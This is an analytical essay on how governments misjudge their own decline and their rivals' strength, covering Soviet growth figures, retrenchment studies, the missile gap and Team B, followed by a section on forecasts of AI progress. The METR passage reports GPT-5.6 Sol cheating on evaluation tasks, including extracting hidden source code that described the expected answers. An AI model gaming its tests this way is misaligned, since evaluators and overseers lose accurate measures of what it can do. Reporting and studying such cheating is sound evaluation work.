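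Charles Kupchan, another political scientist, gives leaders more credit. In *The Vulnerability of Empire* (1994), he asks why Britain, France, Japan, Germany and the United States sometimes adjusted sensibly to shifts in power and at other times pursued self-defeating policies. He attributes the difference to how vulnerable leaders thought their countries were. When a state lacks the resources to face its likely enemies, leaders may have good reason to adopt extreme policies. To win support, they promote a picture of the empire and its needs to the public. That picture shapes public attitudes, the outlook of senior officials and the interests of institutions such as the armed forces. When conditions change, Kupchan argues, leaders are trapped by the beliefs they promoted.

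In Snyder's account, groups promote a bad idea because they benefit from it, whereas in Kupchan's, leaders may begin with a reasonable one. Private papers from the early years could help distinguish the two accounts, because leaders who believed their own assessment of the danger would have made the same case to each other as to the public. Papers from twenty years later would help less, because in both accounts officials by then believe what they say.

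### What did Soviet leaders know between 1975 and 1985?

The Soviet Union took on new commitments in the late 1970s. It supported allied governments in Angola and Ethiopia and invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, while still subsidising Eastern Europe and keeping large forces opposite both NATO and China.

The Soviet economy was slowing down. Factories had to meet output targets measured in roubles, and could do so partly by charging more for slightly altered products. The Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin later recalculated the official growth rates of national income to allow for this hidden inflation.

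| Average growth per year | Official | Khanin |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| 1971–75 | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 1976–80 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 1981–85 | 3.5% | 0.6% |

The leaders could see the slowdown in their own figures, which showed growth falling by more than half. But the official rates imply total growth of 46% between 1975 and 1985, while Khanin's imply only 8%. The American economy grew by about 40% over the same decade. The comparison is inexact because the two countries defined output differently and Khanin's estimates are rough. Even so, an official who trusted the published figures could think the Soviet Union was roughly keeping pace when it may have been falling behind quickly.

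The same error would distort estimates of the defence burden, the military's share of output. Suppose the military took 15 of the economy's 100 units of output in 1975, and its costs grew by 2% a year to reach 18.3 units in 1985. The burden would have fallen to 12.5% at the official rate of economic growth, but risen to 16.9% at Khanin's estimate.

Few Soviet leaders knew what the military cost. The published defence budget stayed below 20 billion roubles for years, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the true figure was 77.3 billion. Gorbachev recalls in his memoirs that Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, asked him and Nikolai Ryzhkov to work on economic policy but refused when they asked to see the budget. Two of the officials responsible for fixing the economy therefore lacked a key budget figure, and foreign commitments do not explain this problem of divided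 assessment.

Some officials did give warnings. In 1979 a commission under Vladimir Kirillin, a deputy prime minister, wrote a bleak report on the economy. The leadership shelved it, and Kirillin lost his post early the next year. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, reportedly told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution.

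The Soviet leadership acted on some of what it knew before it changed its general view. In 1981 it reduced oil deliveries to its allies, and that December the Politburo decided against sending troops to Poland. Andropov told his colleagues that they had to put their own country first. In 1983 he said publicly that the party did not properly understand the society it governed. Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985, went further but was still optimistic about recovery. The party congress of 1986 aimed to double national income by 2000, which would have required growth of nearly 5% a year. The large military cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan came only in 1988 and 1989.

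Overextension is a poor explanation for the bad Soviet figures, because Khanin found serious distortions going back to 1928, long before the Soviet Union had clients in Africa. Soviet leaders probably took on too much because they had overrated their country's strength. They made the commitments of the late 1970s after America's defeat in Vietnam and a rise in oil prices that brought in foreign currency, when they thought the balance of power was moving their way.

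Kirillin's removal fits the idea that leaders reject a diagnosis to avoid its remedy. But the leaders who shelved his report were also old and had spent their careers in a growing economy, so they may simply have doubted it. Snyder sees the Soviet Union as a better learner than Germany or Japan because it retreated when events contradicted its picture of the United States, whereas Germany and Japan kept expanding.

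### How often do declining powers cut back?

A theory built on the Soviet Union could be badly wrong about other states. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) therefore looked for every case since 1870 of what they call acute relative decline. They count a case when a great power falls in the ranking of great powers by economic output and does not regain its place for at least five years. They then checked whether each power retrenched, for instance by cutting military spending, relying more on allies or avoiding disputes.

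They found 18 cases and judged that the declining power retrenched in between 11 and 15 of them, or 61% to 83%. Democracies were about as likely to do so as other states. The authors' own policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, gives some of the averages over five years:

| | Declining powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% |
| Military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% |
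| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (all great powers) |

Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. These figures partly contradict Kennedy's claim that declining powers instinctively spend more. Their military spending rose, but more slowly than other countries'.

Six of the fifteen retrenching states regained their old rank, and none of the three that did not retrench did. MacDonald and Parent take this as a sign that retrenchment works, but the sample is too small to show much. If retrenchment made no difference, the chance that all six recoveries would fall among the fifteen retrenching states is 12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16, or about 27%.

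The results still make it hard to argue that leaders usually fail to notice decline. In their 2018 book, MacDonald and Parent reduced the list to 16 cases and, according to Defense One (2018), found that most states retrenched promptly and in proportion. In the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline* (2018), Parent said that states "were very aware of their declining power".

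That claim goes further than the evidence, because the study begins when one country has already passed another. In the opening growth example, the rival draws level in about year 24. A leading country that noticed nothing for 23 years and then cut its commitments would count as having responded promptly. The study can show that governments rarely ignore a lost rank for long, but not whether they saw the loss coming.

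MacDonald and Parent also found that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched. They see this as leaders matching their policies to circumstances. But a fast decline is easier to see, so we would expect the same pattern if leaders overlooked slow declines. The delay before each government acted would be better evidence than the size of its cuts.

A government can retrench without considering its rivals. Nobody calculated GDP in 1872 or 1908, when the book's two British case studies begin. A finance minister who cuts the army because tax revenue has fallen will appear in the data as a leader who adapted to relative decline.

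### What the GDP rankings leave out

The journal that had published the article later printed two replies to it, with a response from MacDonald and Parent, in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). The historian Philip Zelikow cites Kyle Haynes's letter in connection with the study's reliance on GDP. MacDonald and Parent answered that GDP is objective and that other measures do not work across different times and places.

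Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, also objects that none of the 16 cases involves the United States or China, even though the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62 killed tens of millions of people and wrecked Chinese industrial plans, and American leaders spent much of the 1970s responding to what they saw as decline. He adds that a ranking ignores the size of the gaps between countries, so a country that fell from 45% to 35% of the leader's output would not count as declining if it stayed in second place.

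Zelikow would rather look for periods when a country had a great debate about its own decline. He thinks decline is partly a matter of belief, so a study of how people respond to it should start from what they believed. He expects the resulting list to be about three times as long and still contain many examples of sensible retrenchment.

His method suits a study of responses, but it cannot measure how often leaders miss a decline. There are four possibilities:

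| | Leaders think they are declining | Leaders do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline is real** | Correct alarm | Missed decline |
| **No decline** | False alarm | Correct confidence |

Zelikow's list would contain only the cases in the left-hand column. MacDonald and Parent included only those in the top row, and recorded mainly what governments did, not what leaders thought. To find out how often leaders misjudge decline in either direction, someone would have to record what leaders believed in all four kinds of case.

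Germany in 1914 would appear on Zelikow's list but not on theirs. Its economy had kept its rank, but on 7 July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke gloomily to an aide about Russia's growing military power and Austria's weakness. Accurate or not, his fear influenced the decisions that led to the war.

Guzmán Castro, in *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?*, criticizes the study's choice of countries instead. By the study's own count, only one of its original 18 cases involved a dominant power. The others included West Germany in 1967 and Britain in 1956, which could rely on a stronger ally for protection, as a dominant power cannot. This is a serious objection to using the study as a guide to how the United States will respond to China, which is one of the study's aims.

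Castro also doubts that retrenchment is a single kind of policy. Britain, for example, withdrew from American waters partly to build up its strength against Germany.

### Famous failures and quiet adjustments

Castro's most direct challenge is that overextension should hardly exist if declining powers noticed their position quickly. His examples of overextension are Philip IV's Spain in the Netherlands, Napoleon, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, America in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

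A list like this can mislead if historians write more about disasters than about quiet adjustments. Suppose 100 powers decline, and 80 adjust while 20 cling to commitments they cannot sustain. If historians write well-known books about ten of the disasters and two of the adjustments, a reader of all twelve books would conclude that 83% of declining powers cling on, when the true figure is 20%. Snyder's sample has this problem because he studied five powers at the height of their expansion. His cases can show how overexpansion happens, but not how often. Kupchan's design is better because he compares prudent and self-defeating periods in the same countries.

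MacDonald and Parent's figures are also consistent with Castro's disasters, because between three and seven of their 18 powers did not clearly retrench. Some of his examples, such as Napoleon and Hitler, overreached after a series of victories, when their power was still growing rather than declining.

Zelikow thinks success of this kind is often more dangerous than decline. The United States tried gradual escalation in Vietnam after it had worked in the Cuban missile crisis, and invaded Iraq after a surprisingly easy start in Afghanistan. Russia recovered so well from its defeat in 1905 that its ministers went into the crisis of 1914 determined not to back down again. In each case, leaders seem to have become overconfident before they took on too much.

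## When do governments think a rival is stronger than it is?

Governments have sometimes credited rivals with strength they did not have, although overconfident leaders tend to underrate their rivals. The best-documented example is the "missile gap", the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more long-range missiles than the United States. American analysts had made the opposite error in 1949, when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, so a habit of fearing the worst cannot explain both errors.

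### Sputnik and the missile forecasts

American intelligence had already overestimated how fast the Soviet bomber force would grow. In the mid-1950s it forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of heavy bombers by the end of the decade, but this "bomber gap" never appeared. In August 1960, after concern had shifted to missiles, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* put the Soviet force at 135 heavy bombers, including tankers.

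In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified internal CIA history, American analysts judged in December 1957 that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production had begun, and a CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact.

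By the summer of 1959, American monitors had counted only 25 Soviet missile test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside missile experts had expected. In August the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but it still thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

The agencies then tried to agree on numbers in a series of national intelligence estimates, the government's formal joint judgements. These were their forecasts of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963:

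| Date of estimate | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of main forecast |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA director) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | Same as main forecast |
| **Actual number** | **91** | | |

The short-range forecasts were worse. In February 1960 most agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and the Soviets had four.

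Part of the disagreement was over what to forecast. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected the administration of changing the method to get a more reassuring answer. They questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for most of a day about why his numbers had fallen, though even the lower numbers were far too high.

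### Looking for missiles that weren't there

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. It confirmed only one, the already known test range. Four others were possible, 12 were undetermined, and the rest were doubtful or ruled out.

The Air Force argued that the Soviet missiles existed and that American intelligence was missing them. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because he was worried about Soviet protests and the prospects for arms control.

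CIA analysts found this hard to accept. They asked American contractors what deploying missiles required, and worked out that a Soviet force of 500 might need several hundred thousand construction workers and many factories. Work on that scale should have left some trace, even in places the U-2 had not photographed.

In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief wrote that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates.

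A hypothetical example shows why he had a point. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the Soviets have 20 missile sites or only one, and that American cameras have a 10% chance of having found any given site. The chance of having found none is 0.9^20, or about 12%, if there are 20 sites, and 90% if there is one. An analyst who has seen no sites should therefore lower the probability of a large force from 50% to about 12%. Finding nothing can be strong evidence against a large programme even when coverage is poor, although the evidence would be weaker if the sites were clustered in an area the planes never reached.

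In the August 1960 estimate, most agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of Soviet missile production and had identified no operational launch site. They relied instead on what they believed about Soviet strategy and on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate.

### Satellite photographs and the September 1961 estimate

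The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, ending the flights over their territory. In August the first successful mission of Corona, a secret satellite programme, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Corona's photographs were less sharp, but over the next year they showed that many suspected missile sites contained no missiles.

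Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme when almost nothing existed. The CIA did not rely on his word alone, but it fitted evidence that the Soviets were testing a new, smaller missile. Their first ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and used supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. The Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and wait for the replacement. American analysts had seen them keep testing the old missile and assumed they would deploy it widely.

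The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst who had worked on the problem, as recalling that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. Analysts also counted four later in the 1960s, but the September estimate was less precise.

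It also showed that American agencies, which had overrated one part of the Soviet missile force, had underrated Soviet plans for another. The Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, and apparently wanted more of these weapons than American analysts had supposed.

A high forecast was a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence in 1958, when the Soviets had tested an ICBM before the United States had and hardly anyone could see inside the country. It became harder to defend during 1960, as analysts ran out of places where a large force could be hiding. The Air Force is the hardest to defend, because after seeing the satellite evidence it still estimated about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and expected 250 by mid-1963.

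### The Soviet economy and the defence burden

In 1976 the CIA sharply raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to the military. Its analysts had been counting Soviet weapons and estimating what each one cost, and new evidence indicated that the weapons cost far more in roubles than the analysts had assumed.

Suppose a rival with an economy of 1,000 units buys 100 missiles, and analysts think each costs 1 unit. They will estimate the burden at 10% of the economy. If they learn that each missile costs 2 units, their estimate doubles to 20%, but the rival still has 100 missiles, so it would be a mistake to read the higher burden as a bigger arsenal. The revision means that the rival's factories are less efficient than analysts thought and that its economy is under more strain. It also means that its leaders are willing to sacrifice more for their armed forces, which is alarming,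 though not in the way a bigger arsenal would be.

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, critics accused the CIA of having missed the decline altogether. Perhaps the most influential was Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Douglas MacEachin replied in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that these charges "simply are contradicted by the record". He had been a senior CIA officer, so he was defending his own agency, but he supported his case with an appendix of references to what it had written. A shorter version, *The Record Versus the Charges* (1996), includes the remark that nobody who had read the CIA's annual public reports since 1975 could think they described a booming economy.

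The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* similarly argues that American intelligence understood that the Soviet Union was in trouble and that the Soviet system was the cause. It notes that in 1985 the agencies forecast five years of stability, a period that ended just before the collapse.

MacEachin's defence is convincing on the direction of the Soviet economy but does not settle its size. Andrew Marshall complained that the CIA overestimated the economy's size and so underestimated the burden of Soviet military spending. The CIA could have made that mistake even if it reported the decline accurately, as MacEachin says. If a rival's economy is 40% the size of your own and its growth has slowed to 1%, an analyst who reports growth of 1% and a size of 55% has described the slowdown correctly but overstated the rival's economy by more than a third.

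### Team B

Some critics in the 1970s worried that the CIA was underrating the Soviet threat. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders write competing assessments from the same intelligence. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and is usually the one people mean by "Team B".

Pipes and his colleagues argued that CIA analysts focused too much on hardware and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. This was a fair challenge, because an outside panel that shared none of the CIA's assumptions might have caught the mistake about uranium in the 1940s.

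But the government had picked people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, so most of their errors overstated Soviet strength. They expected the Soviet Union to build many more of its new Backfire bombers than it did. They also suggested that the lack of evidence of a working Soviet system for finding submarines without sound might mean that the Soviets had deployed one that American intelligence had not detected. By that reasoning, no search could count as evidence against a hidden weapon. The Air Force had explained away the failure to find the missiles it expected in much the same way in 1960.

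Comparing competing estimates can still help. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the Air Force throughout the missile gap debate, and officials might have corrected the forecasts sooner by looking into why the services' estimates differed. Team B had no counterpart of people who thought the CIA was too alarmed.

### Who benefited from a high estimate?

Bird and Bird observe that the greatest exaggerations of Soviet strength came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. It operated America's long-range bombers and was acquiring its land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave lower estimates. Opposition senators Lyndon Johnson, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy also used the supposed Soviet lead against the Eisenhower administration.

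These interests explain why some estimates were higher than others better than they explain why all of them were too high. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was 7.7 times the true number. The CIA director's was 4.4 times the true number, although the CIA had no missiles to buy, and the Army and Navy's was 2.2 times, although they had something to gain from a low estimate. Something else must have pushed all the estimates upwards.

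Soviet secrecy made large errors possible, but it does not explain why Washington overestimated Soviet strength after 1957, because secrecy had also hidden the progress of the Soviet bomb before 1949. The information that reached Washington had changed. In the 1940s analysts had geological surveys that made the Soviet programme look slow. After 1957 they had successful tests and Khrushchev's boasts. A government has a reason to look weak when it wants to finish a weapon before anyone can interfere. It has a reason to look strong when it wants to deter an attack before its weapons are ready, as Khrushchev did.

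### When underestimating costs more

Planners may also prefer to overestimate a rival, because being caught unprepared for an attack is much worse than buying too many missiles. Suppose an analyst thinks the Soviets could have any number of launchers from 0 to 200, all equally likely. If each launcher too few in the plan does nine times as much harm as each launcher too many, the planner should prepare for 180 launchers, which the true number has only a 10% chance of exceeding, rather than the middle estimate of 100. In general, if underestimating is k times as harmful as overestimating by the same amount, the planner should choose the number that the true figure has a k/(k + 1) chance of falling below.

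Preparing for 180 launchers is sensible under those assumptions, but it is a misjudgement to report that the rival probably has 180.

In 1960, the Army's intelligence chief distinguished between his estimate of Soviet ICBM strength and what he thought the United States should assume for planning. He believed that on 1 January the Soviets could have launched only a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from test facilities, but he thought it prudent to assume that they had a working force by that date. In June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief similarly asked that the estimate give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had.

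The 1949 error can't be explained by underestimating a rival being more dangerous than overestimating it, since an early Soviet bomb was also a frightening prospect. But after that surprise and Sputnik, analysts had more reason to fear missing a threat than exaggerating one. Parkinson and Potter's account of the Senate hearing shows how this pressure could work. Dulles was attacked for lowering a forecast that he should have lowered much further.

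### Does feeling powerful make people see more threats?

Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, argues that stronger states feel less safe, contrary to what most theories of international relations imply. Drawing on psychological research about bosses and subordinates, he proposes that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which make others look more hostile.

He tested this in July 2021 on 880 adults in Beijing. Each imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months and had a 10% chance of eventually using it against it. Half learned that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and that a strike on its nuclear sites had a 90% chance of success. The others learned that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10% chance of success. The first group rated the threat 0.25 points higher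 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their support for a strike was 0.26 points higher.

In May 2024 he ran a longer version with 1,434 adults in the United States, adding a group whose country was much weaker and whose strike had only a 5% chance of working. Compared with that group, people who led the powerful country gave these answers:

| Statement or question | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | +0.24 |
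| Other countries will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7 points | +0.15 |
| The situation is urgent | 7 points | +0.37 |
| Better to take risky military action now than face losses later | 7 points | +0.96 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10 points | +1.21 |

The effects on perceived threat are small, much smaller than the effect on willingness to attack. Pomeroy treats urgency, risk-taking and confidence as signs of intuitive thinking, and finds that they account statistically for the rise in perceived threat. But people reading the vignette have good reasons to want to act. A strike with a 90% chance of success cuts the risk of a nuclear attack from 10% to 1%, while one with a 5% chance cuts it only to 9.5%. Someone who reasons carefully about these odds will also say that it is better to act now. And a weak country that starts building a bomb next to a much stronger neighbour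 is taking a serious risk, so it could be sensible to suspect its intentions.

A separate experiment by Pomeroy avoids part of this problem. Americans who considered a future crisis over Taiwan under time pressure rated China as more threatening than those who had longer to think. This supports the link between intuition and perceived threat, but it doesn't show that power causes the intuition.

He also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who thought Russia's strength and influence had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. A one-point rise on his measure of felt power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat. The result held when he controlled for ruling-party membership. But the link could also arise because some people believe what the government says about both Russia's revival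 and its enemies. Earlier experiments by other researchers gave mixed results, and one found that people with stronger armed forces perceived less military threat.

Pomeroy's theory does not fit the start of the missile gap well. Sputnik alarmed Americans because it made them feel they had fallen behind. National power also cannot explain why the Air Force's forecast was three and a half times the Army's, since both served the same country.

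Pomeroy's work may be more useful for explaining how people fill gaps in the evidence. It measures how threatening a rival seems, which depends partly on the rival's intentions. In 1960, beliefs about Soviet intentions directly shaped the missile forecasts. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority, so he forecast the number of missiles he thought they would need to achieve it.

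### Races against nobody

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used the missile gap and the wartime atomic bomb to warn that well-meaning experts can rush into races that do not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a version of his argument in 2022.

Many of the scientists who built the American bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942, Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project cost 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. In Belfield's view, the main effect of the American bomb and missile efforts was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Ellsberg later called his part in the missile effort the greatest mistake of his life.

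The German case is a weak example of misjudgement, at least at first. The *Bulletin* article accepts that the scientists were right to go ahead in 1942 on what they knew. It is harder to say what they should have done once they knew more. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme and left the project, the only scientist to leave for that reason. By then the others had spent years on the work, and the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue.

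One reader objected that Belfield picked two cases that supported his warning and mentioned the counterexamples only in passing. The Soviet bomb of 1949 is an obvious counterexample. Belfield agreed that he had not shown that governments usually overrate their rivals. He meant to offer a cautionary tale, so that experts who were told they were in a race would check whether they really were. To find out which error is more common, someone would also have to count the times a government correctly decided that there was nothing to worry about.

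His advice to check is sound, but better information may not stop a race once it has begun. The United States kept building ICBMs after September 1961, even though its leaders knew by then that they were ahead. It already had production lines and military plans that depended on the missiles, and the Soviets were preparing to deploy more of their own.

The *Bulletin* article extends the warning to AI. It cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert who argues that a country could fake an AI advance fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match it. Khrushchev's claims held up for about four years, until satellites photographed the places where his missiles should have been. The article points out that software may be harder to verify than missiles.

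## How well have experts and forecasters judged the pace of AI?

Outsiders can test many AI models themselves, unlike the missiles that Khrushchev could keep from inspectors. Developers and independent testers publish new scores every few weeks, so anyone can soon check a forecast of next year's score. Several groups have collected and graded such forecasts. Most of the forecasters underestimated progress, though some well-known predictions overestimated it.

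### How benchmarks run out

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects.

Percentages are hard to extrapolate. Even when models improve at a steady rate, a straight-line forecast can be too low or too high, depending on where it starts. Suppose the best model solves 2% of a benchmark's tasks, and the odds of success double every six months. Over the next three years the best score will rise to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%, and it will reach 91% eighteen months later. A forecaster who extended the first increase in a straight line would expect 14% after three years instead of 57%. One who extended the last increase, 17 points in six months, would expect a perfect score within the following eighteen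 months instead of 91%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of his own and other people's forecasts, Todd (2026) admits he had not fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer separate them. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted. Models may also have seen the test questions in training, which raises their scores without making them more capable.

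### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to get around this ceiling with its time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human working time, roughly of this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take a person 10 hours, 80% of those that take 2.5 hours, and 9% of those that take 100 hours. METR would report a 50% time horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. The model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on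 Scoring Rules* points out, a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours.

The formula sets no upper limit on the estimate, but the suite has few long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. If a model solves two of those five, its success rate on them is 40%. Solving a third would raise it to 60%, past the 50% line, so a single task can change the estimate a lot.

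In June 2026 METR (2026) ran into a second problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends on what the testers do with these attempts:

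| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. When it tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper limit of that interval was less than five times the lower limit, compared with almost 900 times for Sol with the cheating discarded.

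Counting Sol's dishonest attempts as failures assumes that it could not have solved the tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids this guess but leaves no data for several of the long tasks.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That was a sensible way to judge a single model, but a judgement that relies on the trend cannot show whether the trend has changed.

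### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the next four years. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt reported a year later that the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tested how well image classifiers handled deliberately altered pictures.

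A larger study followed in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others superforecasters with a record of accurate predictions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. These are the average probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened in AI:

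| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

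All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed them all, and the misses should not be counted as four separate failures. Events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen, so one gold medal cannot show that the number was unreasonable in 2022. But together with Steinhardt's results, the errors look too large and too consistent to be bad luck.

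The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. These errors count against the idea that forecasters habitually assume little will change.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

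### The expert panel and the end of 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The panel has also underestimated test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

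A reader's comment on the post makes the record's jump from 7% to 33% look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the top four models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, but by the reader's count only two of those were problems no model had solved before. Some of the jump therefore came from one model solving problems that others had already solved separately.

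METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes, or 18 minutes less than the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

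The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. That is close to the average rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, but progress had since sped up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 2025 doubling time for the 50% horizon at roughly 3.5 months. A forecaster who allowed for some slowing and assumed four months would have predicted about 6.4 hours, and Todd, who is on the panel, predicted six.

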